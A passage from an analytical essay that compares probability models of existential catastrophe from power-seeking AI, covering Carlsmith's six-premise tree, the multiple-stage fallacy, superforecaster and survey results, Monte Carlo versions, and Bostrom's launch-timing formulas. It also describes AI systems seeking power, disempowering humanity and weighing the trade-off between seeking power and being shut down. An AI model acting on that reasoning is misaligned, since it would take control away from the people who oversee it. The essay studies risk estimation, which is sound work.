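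| Incentives | 20–90% | 1.3–5.8% | 3.2–5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1–80% | 0.01–10.3% | 1.9–10.3% |
| High-impact failures | 10–95% | 0.8–7.5% | 0.8–7.5% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5–95% | 0.06–12.2% | 2.6–12.2% |
| Catastrophe | 50–98% | 2.7–5.3% | 2.7–5.3% |

Which premises appear to matter most depends heavily on whether Thorstad is included. With everyone included, alignment difficulty and disempowerment appear to matter far more than the rest. Without Thorstad, the high and low results for those two premises differ by a factor of about five, while those for timelines and high-impact failures each differ by a factor of nine or more.

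The result is the product of the premises' probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the result. The test therefore shows which premise the reviewers disagree about most, though one extreme answer can determine that, and it can't show which reviewer is right. Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that disempowerment would be permanent and wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to the mathematical results others have offered in support of instrumental convergence. Doubts about those theorems are a reason to lower the probability of the alignment premise, but lowering it to one in a thousand would need much more justification.

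The test has a more basic limitation. Even if one premise were certain, the other five would keep the total at or below 12.8 per cent, so no single change can reach Lifland's 30 per cent. Of Daniel Kokotajlo's six values, the one for disempowerment has the largest effect, raising Carlsmith's result from 5 to 12 per cent. None of the other five doubles the result, but all six together raise it to 44 per cent because the increases multiply.

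Reviewers who think alignment is hard usually also think that failures would be hard to contain. Among the ten who gave numbers for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the correlation is about 0.8, or 0.7 without Thorstad. A test that combines Kokotajlo's estimate for disempowerment with Carlsmith's estimates for the other premises describes a position that few people hold.

Carlsmith also changed the probabilities of all six premises at once. Low values gave an overall probability of about 0.1 per cent, and high values gave about 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Drawing the premises' probabilities at random from distributions, as later versions of the tree do, narrowed the range somewhat, but he noted that this method missed some of the correlations between premises.

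### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspects that the number of premises lowers the estimate. A forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise roughly even odds, so with *n* premises the product tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6 per cent for six premises and 12.5 per cent for three. Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two, close to their geometric mean. Critics call this way of underestimating a probability the multiple-stage fallacy.

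Multiplying many very high probabilities can bias the final estimate downward. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* observed that leaving a condition out of a tree is the same as giving it 100 per cent. An analyst who lists ten nearly certain conditions and gives each 99 per cent cuts the final probability by almost a tenth.

The product of the six probabilities will be too low if a forecaster estimates the later ones without fully imagining that the earlier premises have come true. Soares argues that if the first few steps of a prediction have happened, some common cause probably makes the later steps likely too, so the later probabilities should be much closer to 100 per cent than people are comfortable with.

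A common cause of this kind raised the risk by only a quarter in the choice between releasing and withholding a model, but it could matter much more in Carlsmith's tree. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the premises about alignment, high-impact failures and disempowerment have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 per cent. If it is easy, their probabilities are 10, 40 and 10 per cent. The averages are 40, 65 and 40 per cent, which are Carlsmith's numbers. The chance that all three premises hold is the average of 44.1 and 0.4 per cent, or about 22 per cent, whereas multiplying the averages gives only 10.4 per cent. With the other three premises unchanged, the risk of catastrophe is 11 per cent instead of 5. A forecaster who properly conditioned each premise on the earlier ones would have entered 40, 84 and 66 per cent.

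Carlsmith knew of this problem and meant his numbers to be conditional. Still, in a reply printed among Soares's comments, he says he had been thinking of revising the probability of the disempowerment premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment may be more closely correlated than he had allowed. Raising that probability from 40 to 80 per cent would by itself double his overall estimate.

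His main defence is that some predictions require several separate things to happen. For example, it makes sense to split up the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. On this view, the analyst should identify the independent conditions an argument depends on and add no others. If a common cause drives several premises, it should become a premise of its own. Carlsmith suggests two possible common causes, a sudden, concentrated leap in AI capability and general incompetence in society's response. He also thinks that some of the variables are largely unrelated. For instance, the difficulty of alignment does not obviously depend on when APS systems arrive.

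As a check, Carlsmith tried a shorter tree with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because he deliberately made the two versions agree. Soares went through both versions quickly and got 77 per cent with three premises but 69 per cent with six. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

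That drop is also a rough measure of the fallacy's effect, at least on someone on guard against it. Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate by about a tenth, while his estimate is 15 times Carlsmith's. Most of the gap must come from their different beliefs about AI, as Soares himself says. He expects alignment to be too hard to solve in the time available, and he thinks few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. If so, the world would rarely get the warning that Carlsmith hopes for. Carlsmith answers that a rogue system that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme worldwide reaction. Soares agrees that it might, but doubts that any failure will fall within so narrow a range.

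Two other reviewers' estimates are slight evidence of bias. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 per cent, but he stated a total of 65 per cent. In the discussion of the reviews, he attributes the difference to reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities multiply to 0.4 per cent, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He accepted that the long chain might have biased the result downward even if the argument really does have many steps, and Carlsmith agreed this was possible.

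Both gaps are in the direction Soares predicts, and Garfinkel's is large, a factor of about five. But two reviewers' answers can't show whether the product or the direct guess is more accurate. Most of the other reviewers' totals match their products after rounding, so those totals can't test the objection.

### Routes that leave the path

A tree with one path to catastrophe also misses catastrophes that happen some other way. In symbols, if *C* is a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070,

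P(*C*) = P(*C* and all six premises hold) + P(*C* and at least one premise fails).

Carlsmith's product covers only the first term, so it is a lower bound on the sum if his six values are right. He acknowledges this and would add a percentage point or two for the cases it misses. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that looked unattractive to deploy. A system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. The estimate also leaves out dangers other than power-seeking by AI, such as people using obedient AI systems to seize power for themselves.

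Carlsmith told Soares that he doubted the omitted routes account for as much as half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, his values for the premises imply a total of no more than about 10 per cent. Lifland, whose values for the premises multiply to 30 per cent, puts the risk of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at 35 to 40 per cent. Kokotajlo's extra 21 points could likewise include risk from omitted routes as well as a correction for the fallacy, and his figures don't separate the two.

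Lifland's deeper objection is that the tree makes it easy to consider only how likely one system, or one group of systems, is to take over. Humanity is safe only once it reaches a state in which nobody will deploy a system that would take over. If 20 developers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. A reader who pictures a single careful developer may give a low probability to high-impact failures or disempowerment without noticing how many developers there are. Carlsmith accepted that his report could have stressed this more.

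Soares instead writes survival as a chain, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take alignment seriously. With illustrative values of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. The lower-bound argument applies here too, because a single chain understates the probability of its final outcome, so one that ends in survival overstates the risk of catastrophe. An analyst who builds both chains is more likely to notice how much the choice of ending affected the estimate.

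Treating the estimate as a lower bound also doesn't correct for probabilities that are too high. If the disempowerment premise has a probability of 5 per cent instead of 40, Carlsmith's path carries a risk of about 0.6 per cent, and the omitted routes would have to add several times that much to bring the total back to 5 per cent.

### The superforecasters

The superforecasters chose the value of 5 per cent for disempowerment. Open Philanthropy arranged a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for the superforecasters to review the report. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023.

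Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's for timelines (80 per cent), incentives (90 per cent) and alignment difficulty (58 per cent), but much lower for high-impact failures (25 per cent), disempowerment (5 per cent) and catastrophe (40 per cent). They thought the world was about twice as likely as he did to reach the point where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, but that catastrophe was about 50 times less likely to follow if it did. Their low answer to the final premise is partly a value judgement, since the premise concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to take power. Replacing that answer with Carlsmith's 95 per cent raises the product of their medians from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

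The superforecasters' median for the whole path, however, was 1 per cent, five times the 0.2 per cent obtained by multiplying their medians for the separate premises. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians, since each can come from a different person and their product is generally not the median of the individual products. Nine of the first group of reviewers gave numbers for all six premises. The medians of their answers multiply to 9.6 per cent, while the median of their nine products is 3.5 per cent. That gap can arise without any of the nine making a mistake. The product of the medians is the higher figure for these reviewers and the lower one for the superforecasters, so the aggregate figures can't establish how much of a fallacy, if any, the superforecasters committed.

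In answer to a supplementary question, the superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2200, on the condition that AGI exists by 2070. They gave that condition a 40 per cent chance, which implies a 2.4 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200. This is closer to the 1 per cent they gave Carlsmith's path by 2070. The remaining gap could be explained either by the later date, which allows another 130 years for a catastrophe, or by the fact that the supplementary question does not require all six premises to hold.

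Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower estimates. He was also unsure how far to defer to forecasters on questions about the distant future, where nobody has a track record.

Another tournament provides some evidence on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9, 7 and 20 per cent to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests. Experts in the field gave 21, 25 and 44 per cent. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to be cautious about the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will advance. But in the Carlsmith exercise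 they were already more confident than he was that APS systems would arrive. They disagreed with him about whether people would contain the failures, and test scores have little bearing on that.

### Later revisions and disputes

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent without giving new values for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner or had grown more worried about what they would do. If timelines and incentives were both certain, his other four original values would give 9.9 per cent. Progress in AI could therefore account for nearly all of a doubling, with no change in his view of the danger.

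One critic of the incentives premise ridiculed the report for allowing only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Another participant in the same online discussion, who also thought the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, pointed out that this was a misreading. The premise requires strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, and some other design might become more competitive before such systems are feasible. A third participant offered to bet that developers already met any sensible version of the premise, and proposed spending of more than a billion dollars a year as the test. The report does not define a strong incentive, but this has little effect on the total, which rises only from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent if the premise is raised from 80 to 100 per cent.

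The same complaint about structure came up in a dispute over the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who used a chain of five stages to reach an optimistic conclusion. Five stages at 90 per cent each multiply to 59 per cent, and at 80 per cent to about 33 per cent. In a comment on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defender argued that one stage, the blogger's estimate of roughly 70 per cent that current training methods will keep most AI systems aligned, was reasonable if the best of those methods work. This is a more useful way to argue about such a chain. A critic who thinks the total is too low ought to be able to say which conditional probability is wrong or which route is missing.

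Carlsmith has since written that arguments for AI risk, including to some extent his own report, rarely examine the trade-offs facing a system that is not yet overwhelmingly powerful when it decides whether to seek power. Such a system might fail and be shut down, or might get most of what it wants by cooperating. These trade-offs belong in the premise about high-impact failures, and could lower its probability from 65 per cent. Adding them as a seventh premise with a probability of 80 per cent would cut the total from 5.1 to 4.1 per cent, but it would risk counting the same doubt twice, because Carlsmith's 65 per cent may already allow for some systems deciding not to seek power.

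## The same risk tree with distributions instead of single numbers

Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate comes from multiplying six single numbers, although he was unsure of most of them. An analyst can include that uncertainty by replacing each number with a distribution and running a Monte Carlo simulation, as Rasmussen's team did with component failure rates. In each run, a computer draws one value for every premise and multiplies the six. The values in one run might be 80, 90, 20, 50, 30 and 95 per cent, which gives 2.1 per cent. In the next they might be 50, 80, 70, 80, 60 and 95 per cent, which gives 12.8 per cent. After several thousand runs, the analyst can calculate the mean of the products, their median, or the share of them above some threshold.

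The product from each run is a probability of catastrophe, not a simulated future, so the output is a distribution over probabilities. Most of the dispute about such models is over whether and how to reduce that distribution to one number.

### An interactive version of Carlsmith's tree

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built a version of the tree that anyone can run in a web browser. Users choose a time frame, set a slider for each of the six premises, and see the probability of reaching each stage. They can also load the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, individually or together.

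The builders treated all six probabilities as uncertain and fitted a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise. In a logit-normal distribution, the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is normally distributed. This keeps every draw between 0 and 100 per cent. Users can centre the distributions on their own answers and widen or narrow them. The model draws the six values independently.

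Users can also enter how much risk they infer from broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or the way that humans displaced other species. They then choose how much weight to give the tree relative to these considerations, so a weight of 3 makes the tree count three times as much. Participants in a later workshop on the model wanted the broader considerations to count for more than they did by default, and suggested equal weights.

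When the distributions have the reviewers' medians and spread, half of the simulated products are below 1 per cent and a tenth are above about 15 per cent. The builders interpret these figures as the chance that an expert would hold such a view. But of the twelve actual reviewers, four gave totals below 1 per cent and three gave totals above 15 per cent, so the simulated experts are more optimistic than the real ones. A likely cause is Thorstad's two extremely low answers, which stretch the fitted curves for those premises.

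The reviewers' answers also roughly indicate which premises matter most. If the premises are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up, so each premise accounts for a share of the total. Among the nine reviewers who gave numbers for all six premises, alignment difficulty accounts for 56 per cent of the variance and disempowerment for 32 per cent. Leaving out Thorstad reduces the total variance by more than four fifths and changes the ranking, as it did in the test of one premise at a time. High-impact failures then account for 36 per cent, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment for about 21 per cent each.

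### Why the median falls and the mean does not

The builders also started from Carlsmith's own values and widened all six distributions together, to represent less certainty about the inputs. The median of their product, the probability of catastrophe, fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, but the mean hardly changed.

A tree with two premises is enough to show the effect. If each has a probability of 50 per cent, the product is 25 per cent. Now suppose that each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is only 9 per cent, but their mean is still 25. In general, for two uncertain probabilities *X* and *Y*,

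E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*] + cov(*X*, *Y*),

where E stands for the mean and the covariance, cov, measures how far *X* and *Y* rise and fall together. It is zero if they are independent. Widening the two distributions around fixed means then leaves the mean of the product where it was, and the same reasoning extends to six premises. (The mean in the MTAIR model slips slightly because the builders hold each input's median fixed instead of its mean.)

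Rewriting the tree in terms of survival reverses the effect on the median. Suppose that catastrophe will happen unless two efforts both succeed, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The chance of survival is then 25 per cent and the risk 75 per cent. Widening both inputs as before lowers the median chance of survival to 9 per cent and raises the median risk to 91 per cent. Judged by the median, the same extra doubt makes the world appear safer in one tree and more dangerous in the other, although the mean risk is unchanged in both.

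### The 1.6 per cent headline

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* presents the fall as a discovery about AI. Its author, a health economist who writes as Froolow, entered it in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether its estimates of AI risk were wrong. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15 per cent if someone invents AGI.

Froolow asked members of online forums interested in AI risk to answer a modified set of Carlsmith's questions. The survey assumed that AGI would be invented and added a question to distinguish AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

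| Question, given the ones above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
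| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study the number of civilisations in the galaxy. For each question, the computer picks one respondent's answer at random, so a single run may combine the views of six people. It then multiplies the six answers, and repeats both steps 5,000 times.

In 33.2 per cent of the simulated worlds the risk is below 1 per cent, in just over half it is below 3 per cent, and in 7.6 per cent it is above 35 per cent. Froolow's headline risk of about 1.6 per cent is the geometric mean of these results, calculated by multiplying the *n* values together and taking the *n*th root. The arithmetic mean is 9.65 per cent.

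Critics in the online discussion of the essay objected to the geometric mean. If three worlds are equally likely and have catastrophe risks of 0.1, 3 and 50 per cent, the arithmetic mean of the risks is 17.7 per cent and the geometric mean is 2.5 per cent. Among 3,000 such worlds, a thousand of each kind, catastrophe would occur in about 1 + 30 + 500 = 531, or 17.7 per cent. The arithmetic mean is therefore the right probability for betting and for weighing costs and benefits.

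The geometric mean also gives probabilities for catastrophe and survival that don't add up to 100 per cent. The three worlds have survival chances of 99.9, 97 and 50 per cent, with a geometric mean of 78.5 per cent. Adding the geometric mean for catastrophe brings the total to only 81 per cent. Froolow avoided this problem by taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. In the example, this gives 3.0 per cent for catastrophe and 97.0 per cent for survival, but 3.0 per cent is still about a sixth of the right price for the bet.

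One commenter pointed out that the headline figure of 1.6 per cent conflicts with Froolow's own distribution. If 7.6 per cent of worlds have a risk of at least 35 per cent, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 per cent, to the overall probability.

A geometric mean is more defensible as a summary of opinions. Suppose three people with much the same information forecast the same event at 0.1, 3 and 50 per cent. A typical forecast is then about 3 per cent, and some evidence suggests that taking the geometric mean of the odds is a good way to pool such forecasts. One of the critics accepted this method for combining experts' answers to each question, but argued that anyone who then has to act should use the arithmetic mean of the resulting distribution.

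Froolow thought both averages were defensible and cared more about the distribution than about either. But the essay's two main claims depend on different interpretations of the simulated products. If the products are worlds we might live in, we can say that we probably live in a safe one, but then the overall risk is 9.65 per cent. If they are forecasts, 1.6 per cent is a possible summary of them, but the share below 3 per cent describes opinions rather than the world. Even as a summary of opinions, 1.6 per cent is odd, since Froolow acknowledged that almost every respondent had put the risk higher.

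The essay also attributes the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent to uncertainty that earlier analysts had ignored. The averages in the survey table are geometric means of the odds. Replacing them with arithmetic means gives a product of 9.74 per cent, almost the same as the simulation's arithmetic mean of 9.65 per cent. Froolow attributes the small difference to missing survey answers. When the type of average stays the same, using distributions lowers the estimated risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

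### When a distribution is useful

The fall was real in the original application, the search for alien life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord multiplied uncertain factors to estimate the number of civilisations, and they wanted the probability that this number is below one. If a coin toss had decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the mean would be five billion, but there would be a 50 per cent chance of there being none. Wider distributions can increase the probability that the galaxy is empty. In Carlsmith's tree, the product is itself the probability in question, so the answer is its mean. If a coin toss had decided between a risk of zero and a risk of 100 per cent, the overall risk would be 50 per cent.

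To defend the distribution, Froolow gave the example of a house that may have faulty wiring. The chance of a fire is 50 per cent a year if a certain electrician did the work, and 1 per cent otherwise. The owner should sell or rewire the house if it is dangerous, but needs to do almost nothing if it is safe. Preparing for the average risk would suit neither case, so it is worth finding out who did the wiring.

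This is a good argument for splitting a risk by something people can discover, but the survey didn't do that. Suppose two respondents both answer 50 per cent to a question about alignment. One thinks the outcome depends on chance. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible, and that research will soon show which. Different policies make sense under these two views, but the survey records the same number for both. The survey's distribution shows how much respondents disagree, which may have little to do with how the possible worlds differ.

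The disagreement also depends heavily on a few answers. When Froolow dropped the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle" if the inputs are correlated, because the computer picks each answer independently.

Froolow also looked for the questions that best separate worlds with a risk below 3 per cent from those above 35 per cent. The essay recommends research on containment, meaning whether people could stop a misbehaving AGI from disempowering humanity, and suggests that a 60 per cent chance of success would make a safe world very likely. Elsewhere it calls the ease of alignment the best early sign. The experts also differed most from the full group on containment, at 75.9 against 57.0 per cent, which accounts for most of the gap between their two products.

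### A race between catastrophe and safety

In a companion essay, Froolow kept the probabilities the same and changed the structure. Carlsmith's tree covers only the series of steps that lead to an AI catastrophe. But that catastrophe can't happen if something else has already destroyed civilisation, or if researchers have already made AI safe. Froolow therefore modelled which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a different catastrophe (such as a pandemic, permanent totalitarian rule or the deliberate misuse of AI), or a solution to alignment.

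Froolow used the same survey, which had also asked when respondents expected these events. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey put the question, and the median for a solution was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come first. The race model therefore draws both dates at random, thousands of times, and records which event comes first. Froolow fixed the probability of each step in the risk tree at its mean, so that any change in the result would come from the timing.

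The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent, because something else happened first in about a third of the runs that would otherwise have ended in an AI catastrophe. The overall risk of disaster fell by less, since in some of those runs the earlier event was another disaster, such as nuclear war.

Adding competitors to a race can only lower the first runner's chance of winning, so Froolow could learn from the simulation only how large the fall would be. Other structural changes would raise the risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* lists as a limitation that the tree assumes only one AGI is ever invented. If there were two, each with an independent 9.8 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18.6 per cent. This would almost double the estimate, whereas the race cut it by a third.

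The race model also treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, and it leaves out developers who ignore that discovery. It assumes that progress depends on the passing of time, though Froolow acknowledges that money or expertise might matter more. Delaying the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 therefore roughly halves the risk in the model, because researchers have longer to find a solution. A delay would help much less if researchers can learn the most important lessons only by working with advanced systems.

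### Several routes to the same outcome

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) allows for more structural possibilities. Its model, ASI-PATH, is a fault tree whose top event is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. Near the top, the model resembles Carlsmith's tree because six conditions must all hold. For example, someone must build an AI that can repeatedly improve itself, and attempts to contain it must fail.

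Lower down, the tree has OR gates, where any one of several causes is enough. Developers might reach a self-improving AI by designing a new kind of system, by copying a human brain in software, or in some other way. Ruling out one route leaves the others open, whereas blocking any step in a chain like Carlsmith's prevents the outcome. Copying a brain is itself a chain, since it requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model.

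Barrett and Baum also include decision nodes for actions people can choose, such as setting up boards to review risky research. A review board might easily stop a large project to imitate the brain but have little effect on an AI that emerges from networks already in use, so the model represents the board's influence on each route separately. An analyst with the right probabilities could then compare the risk with and without a board. Neither Carlsmith's tree nor the MTAIR sliders make this comparison directly.

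The model also treats timing as less one-sided than the race. Building a self-improving AI early leaves less time to design it safely. But the computers and software available then might make it improve more slowly, which would give people a better chance to contain it. If the second effect is strong, delay could increase the risk.

Barrett and Baum draw a gate marked "AND/OR?" where they don't know how causes combine. One such gate combines safety measures built in before an AI starts improving itself with measures taken while it does so. They don't know whether one success is enough or both must succeed. Suppose each set of measures has a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other. If one success is enough, safety fails only when both sets fail, which has a 9 per cent chance. If both must succeed, safety fails when either set does, which has a 51 per cent chance. An analyst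 who thinks the two structures equally likely should use the average, 30 per cent. Raising the result from 9 to 51 per cent without changing the gate would require raising both failure probabilities from 30 to about 71 per cent.

These figures are invented, because Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities. They considered most of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research. ASI-PATH can therefore show where a structural choice might matter, but not how much that choice would change an actual estimate.

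### Numbers against structure

| Change | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Put distributions on the survey answers and keep the arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |
| Switch from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the odds | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Let a solution or another catastrophe come first | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Use the experts' answers instead of everyone's | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Use Kokotajlo's six values instead of Garfinkel's | 0.4% | 44% |

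Putting distributions around the inputs barely changed the probability to bet on. Switching to a geometric mean changed the result a lot, but only because it answers a different question; the risk itself stayed the same. Froolow's race changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, about as much as replacing all the respondents' answers with the experts'. Replacing one of Carlsmith's reviewers with another changed it by far the most, even leaving out Thorstad and Soares, whose totals are even further apart.

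On this evidence, the choice of numbers has changed the results more than the choice of structure. But dozens of people have supplied numbers for Carlsmith's tree, while the race is a single structural change that could only lower the risk. The effects of numbers and structure are also hard to separate, because people's numbers partly reflect the structure they have in mind, such as how many developers they picture. Participants in the MTAIR workshop found a similar problem with the premise about alignment difficulty, which can be true both in a world where every advanced system seeks power and in one where safe systems help defend against the others. Each respondent has to average over such worlds before estimating the later premises, and a distribution fitted to the answers can't show how they did it.

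## Models of when to launch superintelligence

Carlsmith's tree and its successors estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk falls while researchers work on safety, whoever could launch a superintelligence also has to decide how long to wait. Waiting is also dangerous, because a war or a pandemic may come first and people keep dying of old age. The most detailed model of this choice is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He finds that people alive today can gain from a launch even if it is quite likely to kill them all.

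The finding depends on a few inputs. Some are estimates, such as how fast safety research reduces the risk, and others are value judgements, such as whose deaths count and how much a year of life in the distant future is worth. Both enter the formulas as numbers, so an analyst can test them the same way.

### Waiting against launching

Damon Binder's earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), as Bostrom summarises it, includes little except the basic trade-off between a background risk that accumulates while humanity waits and a single risk at launch.

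Let *h* be the yearly rate of the background risk and *p* the risk of a catastrophe at launch. If humanity launches after *t* years, it survives both dangers with probability e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*). Another year of waiting lowers this by a fraction *h*. But if research reduces the launch risk at a rate *k* a year, waiting also raises the chance of a safe launch, by a fraction *kp*/(1 − *p*). The best moment is when the loss equals the gain:

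*h* = *kp*/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, so that *k* = −ln(0.95) = 0.0513. If the background risk *h* is 1 per cent a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 16 per cent, which takes 22 years. If *h* is 0.1 per cent a year, it should wait until the launch risk has fallen to 1.9 per cent, which takes 64 years. The best time to launch therefore depends heavily on *h*, and Bostrom mainly changes what *h* measures.

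### The break-even risk

Binder's background risk threatens humanity as a whole. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and for them the main background risk is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

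In his simplest model the choice is between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might reduce everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

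(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

This is the break-even risk. Bostrom also considers the case where superintelligence fails to stop ageing and life expectancy after launch is 60 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk rises to 67 per cent.

Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" based on the paper's model. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy. People might reasonably care about other things, and launching later might be better than launching now or never.

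The calculation assumes everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77 per cent. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. One participant in the discussion thought a more likely failure was an AI that served a few powerful people and let them dominate everyone else for ever. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the break-even risk would be about 49 per cent.

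### The timing rule

Bostrom's next model lets the launch wait while research makes it safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly rate at which people die before a launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, so that life expectancies are 1/*m*₀ = 40 and 1/*m*₁ = 1,400 years. The launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at rate *k*, so after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*). The expected remaining life of someone alive today is

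E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by their life expectancy after a successful launch.

One can find the best date by asking what another year of waiting does for someone who is still alive. It gives them a year of ordinary life. It lowers the launch risk by *kp*, which is worth *kp*/*m*₁ years. Against that, they have a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and losing what the launch would have given them, which is (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years on average. These balance when

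1 + *kp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule: launch when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

Bostrom states the same result as a launch date, *t*\* = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*\*), and launch is immediate if the risk is already below *p*\*. The initial risk affects how long people must wait, but not the risk they should finally accept.

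With an initial risk of 50 per cent and 5 per cent safety progress a year, *p*\* is 0.0243/0.0763, or 31.8 per cent, and the risk falls to that level after 8.8 years. A reader who programmed the model independently and posted the results under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also got a launch at a risk of 32 per cent, with a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once. The reader found one misprint in the paper's main table. For an initial risk of 95 per cent and 1 per cent progress a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.4.

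Long waits are best when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. In Bostrom's table, with an initial risk of 50 per cent, it is best to launch immediately if research removes 1 per cent of the risk a year, to wait 9.4 years if it removes 10 per cent, and to wait under two years if it removes 90 per cent. An early launch date can therefore mean either that research will soon remove most of the risk or that it is too slow to make waiting worthwhile.

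### What the 1,400 years do

The rule can also be written as a product:

*p*\* = (1 − *m*₁/*m*₀) × *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *k*).

The first factor is the break-even risk from the choice between launching now and never launching, and the second is Binder's rule with ordinary mortality as the background risk. With 5 per cent progress the second factor is 33 per cent, so no life expectancy can justify launching at a higher risk. In the table, the initial risk stays at 50 per cent and only the life expectancy after launch changes.

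| Life expectancy after launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Launch when risk reaches | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% | 3.6% | 51 |
| 60 years | 33% | 10.9% | 29.7 |
| 100 years | 60% | 19.7% | 18.2 |
| 200 years | 80% | 26.2% | 12.6 |
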